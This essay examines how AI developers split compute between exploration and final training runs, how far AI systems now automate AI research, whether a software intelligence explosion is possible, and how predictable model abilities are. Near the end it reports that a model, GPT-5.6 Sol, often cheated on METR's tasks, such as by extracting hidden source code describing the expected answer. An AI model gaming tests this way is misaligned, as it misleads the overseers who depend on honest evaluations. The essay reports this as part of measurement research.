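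The sample is also small, at three companies, and its spending figures are already out of date. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. No one has published a comparable estimate of how much of this spending went to final runs.

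Anthropic came closest on 26 October, when it filed publicly for a stock market listing (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). It had spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this, about two-thirds, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. That figure combines final runs, experiments and everyday use by staff, so it can't serve as a fourth case.

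More data may become available. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public should be able to follow how AI companies allocate their compute. Such figures would help show how much of building AI is exploration if they listed final training runs, experiments, and synthetic data production separately.

### Learning from the leaders

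If leading companies have to explore, companies that follow them should be able to skip some of that exploration. They can read the leaders' papers, hire their researchers, listen to rumours and study how their models behave. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because a company can then put its money into one approach that it knows can work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this effect to the four-minute mile.

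DeepMind's protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 is a good example. A small academic team knew only the broad outline of its design, but within seven months built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. The team may also have used less than half as much compute as DeepMind. Reasoning models spread in a similar way. After OpenAI announced o1, several companies had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with a tenth of the compute used for o1, though this involves a lot of guesswork about o1.

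A follower can also distil a leader's model. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggested, that would be around 130 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into a series of smaller models.

Those models show how much ability distillation can preserve. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and scored 80% on AIME, the math competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 73%, one with 7 billion scored 56%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. On an easier set of math problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored less than five points below R1. A company that chose its benchmarks carefully could make a distilled model look almost as capable as the original.

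Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation might let a follower reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning if it wants a model that reasons well in many settings. Leaders can also keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

Denain and Wu therefore predict that followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax's share was 22.6% and OpenAI's was 9.6%, which fits the prediction. Z.ai's share, 12.3%, doesn't clearly fit.

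MiniMax's result depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's final-run share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 24%. That is too low because it excludes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments behind them. If Hailuo took a third of MiniMax's R&D compute, in line with its share of revenue, final runs would make up about 18% of the rest.

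Data from more companies would help, but even then the share of spending that goes to final runs wouldn't reliably show whether followers explore less, because a follower can save on both experiments and the final run. Suppose a leader spends $90 million on experiments and $10 million on its final run. A follower that learns from the leader spends only $9 million on experiments, and what it learned also cuts the cost of its final run to $1 million. Both companies spend 10% on final runs, even though the follower has avoided nine-tenths of the exploration.

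The absolute amounts fit the prediction better. Excluding final training runs, OpenAI spent about 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. Yet the best open-weight models, many from Chinese companies like these two, were only a few months behind the best closed models. Companies with so much less money for experiments probably could not have got that close without learning a great deal from the leaders. This evidence is only suggestive, since the periods differ and OpenAI was also developing more products.

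Even so, both followers spent over three-quarters of their R&D compute on something other than final runs. This would be hard to explain if the leaders had found a recipe that anyone could copy. A published method still has to work with the follower's own data, chips and model design, and Marin's and Hugging Face's experience suggests that getting it to work takes many experiments.

### Why a company with a recipe keeps exploring

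Epoch AI suggests that leading companies may be more cautious because their training runs are so large. A failed gamble on a run many times larger costs many times more, which gives the company a reason to stick to methods it has already tried. Companies with less compute have more reason to gamble on an unusual idea that could save a lot of it.

A failed training run may lose a richer company more money without putting the company at greater risk. Final training runs took a larger share of MiniMax's budget than of OpenAI's, so a failed run could hurt MiniMax more. The richest companies have also developed new ideas themselves. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

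Caution about the final run can even lead to more exploration, because the company wants to test each change before risking hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Developers often call these tests "derisking runs". By the time the final run starts, the company may be following a recipe quite strictly, but it developed that recipe through earlier experiments.

The recipe view is therefore most accurate for the final pre-training run, and for a company repeating its own earlier methods with more compute. It may also be right about the broad ideas, if McGrew's forecast for 2035 proves correct. It is much less accurate about how developers find new methods, especially in reinforcement learning.

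Exploring less and simply training a larger version of the last model is an unattractive option for a leading company. McGrew says that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of its pre-training compute, so each equal improvement requires multiplying the compute again. If one improvement takes ten times as much compute, a company that has just spent $400 million on a run needs $4 billion for the next one at the same prices. It may also have to wait years for a new data centre. Meanwhile, a competitor may find a method that gets more from the chips it already has, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

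## What makes exploration productive, and can AI systems do it?

The company that runs the most experiments won't necessarily find the next better method. Hugging Face could have run ten times as many small experiments on SmolLM3 without discovering the model's faulty random seeds, because every version it compared had the same fault. It found the cause by running a single test of a different kind.

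What a research team finds out depends on how many experiments it runs, how informative they are and how much the team learns from each. As a rough formula,

output = N × i × m

where N is the number of experiments, i is the information an average experiment could reveal, and m is the share of that information the team manages to use. As far as the random seeds were concerned, i was zero in SmolLM3's small experiments. Marin's loss spikes are an example of m. Each spike was an unplanned experiment, and the team learned more from them once it noticed that an unusually large update always came first.

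Spending more money directly increases the number of experiments, but not their quality. In a simple case, we can calculate how much a better choice of experiment is worth.

### What a small test is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, because the person making it learned something first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has an idea for a new training method. A full test costs 100 and success is worth 500, but only 10% of such ideas work. Testing the idea directly would lose 50 on average (0.10 × 500 − 100 = −50), so the researcher should drop it.

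A pilot experiment on a small model costs 5. Of the ideas that work, 80% look promising in the pilot, but so do 20% of those that don't. Out of 100 ideas, 10 work and 8 of these look promising, along with 18 of the 90 bad ones. The team runs a full test on these 26 and gains

8 × 500 − 26 × 100 − 100 × 5 = 900,

or 9 per idea. The pilot has turned a hopeless set of ideas into a profitable one, even though most of the ideas that pass it still fail.

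Now suppose the researcher proposes better ideas, so that 20% of them work. The same pilot then passes 16 good ideas and 16 bad ones, and the average gain rises to 43. The table compares this with other ways to improve the process.

| Version | Full tests per 100 ideas | Average gain per idea |
|---|---|---|
| No pilot, test everything | 100 | −50 |
| Pilot as described | 26 | 9 |
| Pilot costs nothing | 26 | 14 |
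| Pilot passes half as many bad ideas | 17 | 18 |
| Pilot never makes a mistake | 10 | 35 |
| Original pilot, but 20% of ideas work | 32 | 43 |

In this example, better ideas help more than even a perfect pilot. Running the original process on twice as many ideas would only double the total gain, assuming the extra ideas were as good as the first ones. But doubling the share of ideas that work may be far harder than improving a pilot, and the table doesn't account for that difficulty.

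A pilot can also waste money. If half of the ideas worked, testing them all directly would gain 150 per idea. An idea that looked bad in the pilot would still have a 20% chance of working, just enough for a full test to break even. The team would gain nothing by dropping it instead of testing it, so the pilot would cost 5 without improving the result.

### Research taste

Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to make such choices well. It is a learned sense of which experiments are likely to be informative, and it includes both making good proposals and recognising bad ones early. *Research Taste Exercises* defines the term slightly more narrowly, roughly as the ability to choose good problems. It explains that people acquire this ability slowly because finding out whether an idea was good often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year.

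Some habits carry over between fields, such as changing one thing at a time or asking what result would prove an idea wrong. But a sense of which changes will matter comes from having seen many succeed and fail in the same field. A good chemist has no particular reason to know how much code belongs in a language model's training data. Even the SmolLM3 team, who had relevant experience, tried an amount that made the model's English worse.

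Taste also goes out of date, because as a field advances, researchers work further from the cases on which they formed their intuitions. Marin's researchers had trained stable models without QK-Norm and reasonably concluded that they could leave it out. But their 32-billion-parameter model had loss spikes, which they later fixed by adding QK-Norm.

A simple model treats taste as a stock that grows with experience and wears away. Let each of N experiments a year add an amount g to the stock, and let a fraction d of it become useless each year. The stock stops changing when gains equal losses:

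g × N = d × T, so T = gN / d.

With 20 experiments a year, g = 1 and d = 0.4, taste levels off at 50 units. In a field that moves twice as fast, it levels off at 25. If researchers use AI to run twice as many experiments, and the field therefore moves twice as fast, taste still levels off at 50. Researchers would then make more discoveries but be no better at judging what to try next.

AI systems pick up some taste from the papers and textbooks they are trained on. A developer could add more by training them on laboratory notes or interviews with experts. But this gain would come only once and would fade like any other, and experts find much of what they know hard to put into words. To have lasting taste, AI systems would have to learn from their own experiments. They have a large advantage over people here, because a developer can train a single model on the experience of thousands of copies,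 while a human researcher can pass on only what fits into a conversation or a paper.

### Can reasoning replace experiments?

If better thinking leads to better choices, a sufficiently intelligent researcher might seem able to do without experiments altogether. Probability theory sets a limit to this. Let A and B be two hypotheses, and E all the evidence so far. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

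The left side is how much more likely A is than B given the evidence. If both hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the evidence doesn't change their relative odds. A researcher can still prefer the simpler hypothesis, but that preference predates the evidence. To learn more, someone has to make an observation for which A and B predict different results.

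The rule assumes that the researcher has already worked out what each hypothesis predicts, but researchers often haven't, so careful thought can replace some experiments. For example, someone could have found the fault in SmolLM3's random seeds by reading the code closely enough. Whether Marin 32B needed QK-Norm was harder to answer without an experiment, because other developers' experience supported both answers.

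Simulation doesn't remove the limit. The Go programs that Sutton discussed became very strong partly by playing against themselves, which was possible because the rules of Go are completely known. Each practice game was still an experiment, though it took very little time and computation. In most fields, nobody knows all the rules. A simulation of a new material contains what its programmers learned from earlier experiments, and if they left out an effect because nobody had discovered it, no number of simulated tests will reveal it.

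AI research is unusual in that it already takes place inside a computer. An exact simulation of a training run would be the training run itself and would take just as much compute. Researchers can use small models and scaling laws as substitutes that need less compute, but these can mislead when the method that works better at small scale works worse at large scale.

So experiments remain necessary wherever existing evidence leaves the answer open, but this sets no lower limit on how many a much better reasoner would need. In the invented example, a researcher who could tell by thought alone which 10 of the 100 ideas worked would save 90 full tests.

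### Exploration inside reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, "exploration" means the model's own attempts during training. In *The Era of Exploration*, Jiang (2025) argues that future progress will depend more on this kind of exploration than on adding parameters, because people produce new text far more slowly than models use it up.

The model learns nothing from a problem unless at least one of its attempts succeeds. With 16 attempts and a 10% chance of success on each, it will succeed at least once on 81% of problems. If the chance is 0.1%, that falls to 1.6%.

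Learning from nothing is hopeless in a space as large as language. Jiang cites a known lower bound for simple tasks in which a program can list every situation and action in a table. The number of attempts needed grows at least in proportion to

S × A × H² / ε²

where S is the number of possible situations, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an attempt, and ε how far the result may fall short of the best possible one. A small game with 100 situations, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1 gives 16 million, ignoring a constant factor. For a language model, every possible beginning of a text is a different situation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are already 10⁵⁰ different beginnings that are ten tokens long.

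Pre-training solves this problem by making sensible attempts likely from the start. Jiang calls its upfront cost to the developer an "exploration tax". This would explain why small models reason much better after distillation from a large one. They may have enough capacity to reason, but they rarely find good solutions by themselves, and distillation gives them the benefit of the large model's pre-training. The drawback is that a pre-trained model mostly tries the sorts of things to which it already assigns high probability.

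Some evidence suggests that better exploration during RL training would help. In earlier work on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically, Jiang and co-authors added a stronger exploration strategy to an existing RL algorithm and doubled its performance on levels it hadn't seen. But Procgen is much simpler than the problems language models train on. Jiang concedes that better exploration strategies have had few successes with language models, perhaps because they require too much computation.

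What a model experiences in RL depends on two separate choices, which Jiang calls "world sampling" (which problems it works on) and "path sampling" (which attempts it makes at each problem). The training algorithm handles the attempts, but researchers still largely choose the problems. Jiang expects choosing problems to resemble selecting pre-training data, where it is hard to explain why one item helps with another. Using the whole training budget on a few problems could produce a model that is good only at those problems, but spreading it across too many would leave too few attempts at each, and the model might learn little from any of them.

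An AI system that does research also has to decide what to try while it is working on a problem, using results it has just obtained. RL training by itself doesn't require this.

### What AI systems now do in AI research

AI systems have improved most clearly on research tasks where someone else has chosen the goal. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the benchmark's maximum score fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a useful skill for a researcher, but it involves little exploration because the paper already contains the answer.

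PostTrainBench comes closer to research. An AI agent receives an open-weight model and has ten hours on one chip to try to improve it through post-training. The agent has to decide which data and methods to try, and a poor choice uses up some of that time. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Opus 5 later reached 34.1% and Fable 5 reached 41.8%, compared with a human baseline of 51.1%.

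A start-up called Intology raised Opus 5's score to 44.7% with Locus, a specialised harness. The ten extra points came from this software around the model, so a score for the model alone can seriously understate what it can do. Intology also made a version of the test without the usual compute limit. With more than 4,000 chip-hours, at least 400 times the standard allowance, Locus scored 51.6% and beat the official post-trained release of a small Qwen model. The company reports that the benchmark's creators verified its results on the standard test and checked for cheating.

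The larger test used at least 400 times the compute of the standard test, but the score was only 7 points higher. The two tests differ, so this comparison is rough, but the extra compute seems to have raised the score less than the harness did. PostTrainBench also gives the agent a goal and an automatic score. An agent that does well on it can search efficiently for a better method, which is part of research taste, but it hasn't shown that it can pick a problem worth solving.

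Evidence from inside the companies covers a wider range of work, though outsiders can't check most of it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

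By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour in its research organisation. That is about 25 hours of agent time per person per working day, equivalent to everyone having one agent running around the clock. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed attempt adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

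OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Exploratory tasks are probably overrepresented among these, since it often takes months to tell whether an experiment was worth doing.

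High-level planning made up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. That is weak evidence about taste, because deciding to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for a single experiment takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI states directly in the same article that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, so N in the rough formula has gone up. OpenAI can't attribute the whole increase to agents, because its researchers also had much more compute than in 2025. It also hasn't reported whether the average experiment has become more or less informative.

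Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of the work AI does, from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does everything without a human. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI collaborates under close direction, and none was at AL5.

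Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used AI to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists for such measurements. The result must also depend on how Anthropic divides up the work. If fixing a hundred small bugs counts for more than choosing the design of the next model, the index could rise a long way before Claude made any important decision. Even at AL4, a person writes the high-level prompt, which may contain most of the research taste.

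Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose people do 74 units of work, Claude leads 26, and supervising Claude takes no time. The company then does 100 units instead of 74, which is 35% more. Some of the 26 units may be work nobody would have bothered with before, so the gain in useful research could be smaller. It could also be larger, because Claude speeds up much of the work people still lead.

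Anthropic's own estimate is consistent with a gain of roughly that size. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the research was moving twice as fast.

Such estimates deserve caution. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, which relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the sample size and framing, and its earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. The automation index avoids some of these problems by using work records, but it only counts who did what, so someone must still judge the speed of research. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked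 how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it.

### Does compute limit the acceleration?

If AI systems speed up AI research, they help to build better AI systems, which could speed it up further. Some researchers expect this loop to compress several years of progress into one through better software alone, which they call a software intelligence explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the opposing view that progress would speed up but something would block the loop. New algorithms might become harder to find, or finding them might take more compute than developers can quickly add.

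A little algebra shows what the two sides disagree about. Assume a fixed number of chips, and assume that software twice as efficient provides twice as much AI labour on them. Let each doubling of all the research done so far improve the software by r doublings. Let each doubling of AI labour raise the rate of research by a doublings, where a is below 1 if researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Then progress keeps accelerating if

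r × a > 1.

Suppose r = 1.5. If only labour matters, a = 1 and the product is 1.5, so each doubling arrives sooner than the last. If half the effect of extra labour is lost in waiting for chips, a = 0.5 and the product is 0.75, so progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. In this simple model, whether a is 0.6 or 0.7 determines whether the explosion happens, because the product is 0.9 in the first case and 1.05 in the second.

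The value-of-information example shows how a could be low. Each idea costs 5 for its pilot and, on average, 26 for full tests. If agents did the pilots for nothing, the cost per idea would fall only from 31 to 26. Human time can limit progress in the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review has become the constraint at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of the code. Engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. When one part of a process gets faster, the slowest remaining part limits the overall speed.

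But better judgement can save compute as well as labour. When the share of good ideas doubles in the example, the team runs 32 full tests instead of 26 and gets twice as many successes, so each success takes about 40% fewer full tests. More efficient algorithms also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. This saving shrinks if the experiments must stay close in size to the final training run, which keeps growing.

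People who doubt that large experiments are the bottleneck argue that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which should have left room for fewer and fewer experiments near that size. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithms should have improved more and more slowly over the past ten years, and they see no such slowdown. One reply is that an individual company may not have cut back at all. Whether its final run costs $1 million or $100 million, it can run 500 experiments at a thousandth of that size for half the price of the run. The number of such experiments could have stayed the same at the richest companies while it fell everywhere else.

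An episode in August 2026 gives some idea of how scarce compute is at OpenAI. On 7 August the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the RL work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for those chips. We can't estimate a from this episode, because it doesn't show how much less the replacement experiments were worth. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks diminish.

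Data could be another limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that today's algorithms would need enormous numbers of examples to learn every job in the economy. But it argues that AI systems would first become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre and then invent algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, so data would slow the explosion but not prevent it.

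Critics of this view reply that efficient learning doesn't help when the relevant data has never existed. Nobody has written down most of what people learn by practising a job, and an AI researcher that doesn't know the job can't tell whether a simulated version of it is any good. This objection applies less to AI research itself, because a training run produces its own data and some of its results are easy to measure. An AI system could therefore become an excellent AI researcher while remaining a beginner in fields where it hasn't been able to practise.

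## How much can developers know about a model before they train it?

If developers could predict the results of their experiments, they wouldn't need to run them. Before a large training run, they want to know the model's final loss, its benchmark scores, and whether it will have particular abilities, such as finding security flaws. Loss is by far the easiest of these to predict.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast. GPT-4 was too expensive to train several times with different settings, so OpenAI built training methods that behaved predictably at every size. It used them to train much smaller models, some with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a scaling law to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. The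 prediction was very accurate. Marin's 2026 forecast, which came within 0.2%, shows that an open project can do this too.

Loss is predictable partly because it is an average over an enormous number of tokens, so surprises on individual tokens mostly cancel out. But the average also hides differences between models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in how well they do tasks.

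### From loss to benchmark scores

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would write working programs for problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The pass rate is the share of attempts that work. Averaged over a group of problems, it roughly followed

−log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and α and k are constants found from smaller models. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the left side by the same factor.

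Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with 1/10,000 of the planned compute has a pass rate of 3% on some similar problems, and a model with 1/1,000 has a pass rate of 10%. The negative natural logarithm of the pass rate falls from 3.51 to 2.30, so the tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.657. At the same rate, three more tenfold increases would bring it to 2.30 × 0.657³ = 0.65, a pass rate of 52%.

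This forecast depends heavily on the weakest model's pass rate. A rate of 2% would give a prediction of 63%, and a rate of 4% would give 43%. Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI used only problems that its small models sometimes solved. It set aside the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training finished. Most of the predictions were accurate, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method worked well where small models already had some ability, but it couldn't be used on the problems where GPT-4 was most likely to do something new.

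Even a clear trend can reverse. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, in which a model judges whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 did far better than these earlier models, so extending the trend would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement.

Researchers have since found better ways to measure weak models. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) gives a model several attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model with a 1% chance per attempt would solve 63% of problems within 100 attempts, which is much easier to measure than 1%. Researchers can adjust the number of attempts to make a score more predictable.

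Researchers disagree about how well such methods work in general. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that scores on several popular benchmarks rise predictably with the pre-training budget. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that the relation between loss and task scores closely fitted a simple linear law, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Both findings can be true if a formula works for certain benchmarks and a fixed recipe but often fails elsewhere. A developer still has to find out whether a formula works for its own benchmarks and recipe.

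A more flexible method can reduce the error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on the training histories of open models, because some task scores rise steadily while others level off or fall. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. But the method extends scores that the developer has already observed, so it is more useful for deciding whether to continue a training run than whether to start one.

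### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some abilities have seemed to appear unpredictably as models grew larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply.

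Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Scores had not improved with model size, so GPT-3's developers reasonably but wrongly concluded that more scale might not help. They suspected the model's design or training objective and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

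*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such jumps come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of success is the same at each step and independent of the other steps. Its chance of completing the task is then its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power. The table also shows a task with 100 steps.

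| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

Accuracy per step can improve gradually while success on the whole task rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 such tasks and look incapable.

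Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On two arithmetic tasks, the GPT-3 family's scores jumped when the whole answer had to be right, but rose smoothly when the researchers counted how much of each answer was wrong. With enough extra test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the stricter score. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The researchers acknowledged that the errors in a real answer are not independent, but the simple formula still matched the general shape of the results.

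A later case fits their explanation well. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on questions that take several steps to answer. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then rose suddenly. A line fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted how the stronger ones would do at every intermediate step, but not at the last one. In one group of questions, the last step was a simple division. Since division is not a new ability for a large model, the weaker models had probably made a mistake before they reached that step.

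Wei and colleagues had considered whether scoring explained the jumps. On six of their tasks, loss was already improving while the scores stayed flat. They still thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only has to choose the right category. But those choices are also scored as either right or wrong, so if the probability a model gives to the right one of two options rises from 49% to 51%, its answer changes from wrong to right. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored Google's LaMDA models on those probabilities instead of the final choice, the jumps disappeared.

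However, making a curve smooth doesn't necessarily make it predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers first measured the probability a model gives to the right answer among everything it could write. On one science benchmark, this probability was strongly correlated with training compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they considered only the answer options listed in each question, and it fell further when they scored the model's final choice.

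The score is hard to forecast because developers also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 3% and the most likely wrong answer 2%, and a larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model answers incorrectly. Scoring the probabilities instead of the final choice had removed the jumps in the earlier study, but it did not solve this problem.

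Other researchers think some jumps are real. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues found that certain abilities appear only once loss falls past a tipping point, even with continuous scoring. If so, a developer could predict when its next model would reach a known tipping point, because loss is predictable, but it could not know about one that no model had reached yet.

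*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including measures of the models' vocabulary. Scoring rules can't easily explain these changes, so they are evidence that a model can reorganise suddenly, though they don't show that a much larger model will suddenly become good at, say, chemistry.

Some apparent jumps in ability may also depend on how researchers test the model. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute many supposed emergent abilities to a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing models both with and without such examples. It also recommends looking at easy and hard questions separately, since combining them can create the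 appearance of a threshold.

### When a gradual improvement has a sudden effect

A model that completes nine steps out of ten may be useless to someone who wants a working program, or to a fraudster who wants a working attack, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for them. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99.9%, its success rate on a 100-step task rises from under 1% to 90%. A job the model could almost never do can therefore become routine without any sudden change inside the model.

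The same arithmetic magnifies errors in a forecast. If a developer predicts an accuracy of 99% per step and the model achieves only 97%, its chance of getting ten steps right is 74% instead of the predicted 90%. For 100 steps, it is 5% instead of 37%. Real tasks add uncertainty because a model may notice a mistake and correct it, or get confused and make more. A forecast of how well a model will do the simple parts of a job is therefore a poor guide to when it will be able to do the whole job.

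Developers also have to think of an ability before they can forecast it. A scaling law needs scores from smaller models, and those scores don't exist for a test that nobody has written.

### What testing can miss in a finished model

Developers can test a model once they have trained it, but the results depend on elicitation, the work of getting the best performance out of the model. Elicitation includes writing good prompts, providing tools and choosing a harness.

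ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra, with the same parameters, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

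Memory mattered more than how long the model reasoned. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness, well above its best result with the standard one. The higher-scoring test also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had found a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew past 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large difference in its own tests of Astra too.

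The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other comes closer to measuring what people can get from the product. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% on the other harness with Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. That is still an enormous increase for two models only four points apart on the ECI, and a developer who had known Astra's ECI score in advance could hardly have predicted it.

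The benchmark's designers were also surprised, because they had expected models to need many more moves than people even in games the models solved. With the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

In June 2026 METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, because the model often cheated. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three estimates, one for each way of counting such attempts.

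| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the middle estimate has an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work.

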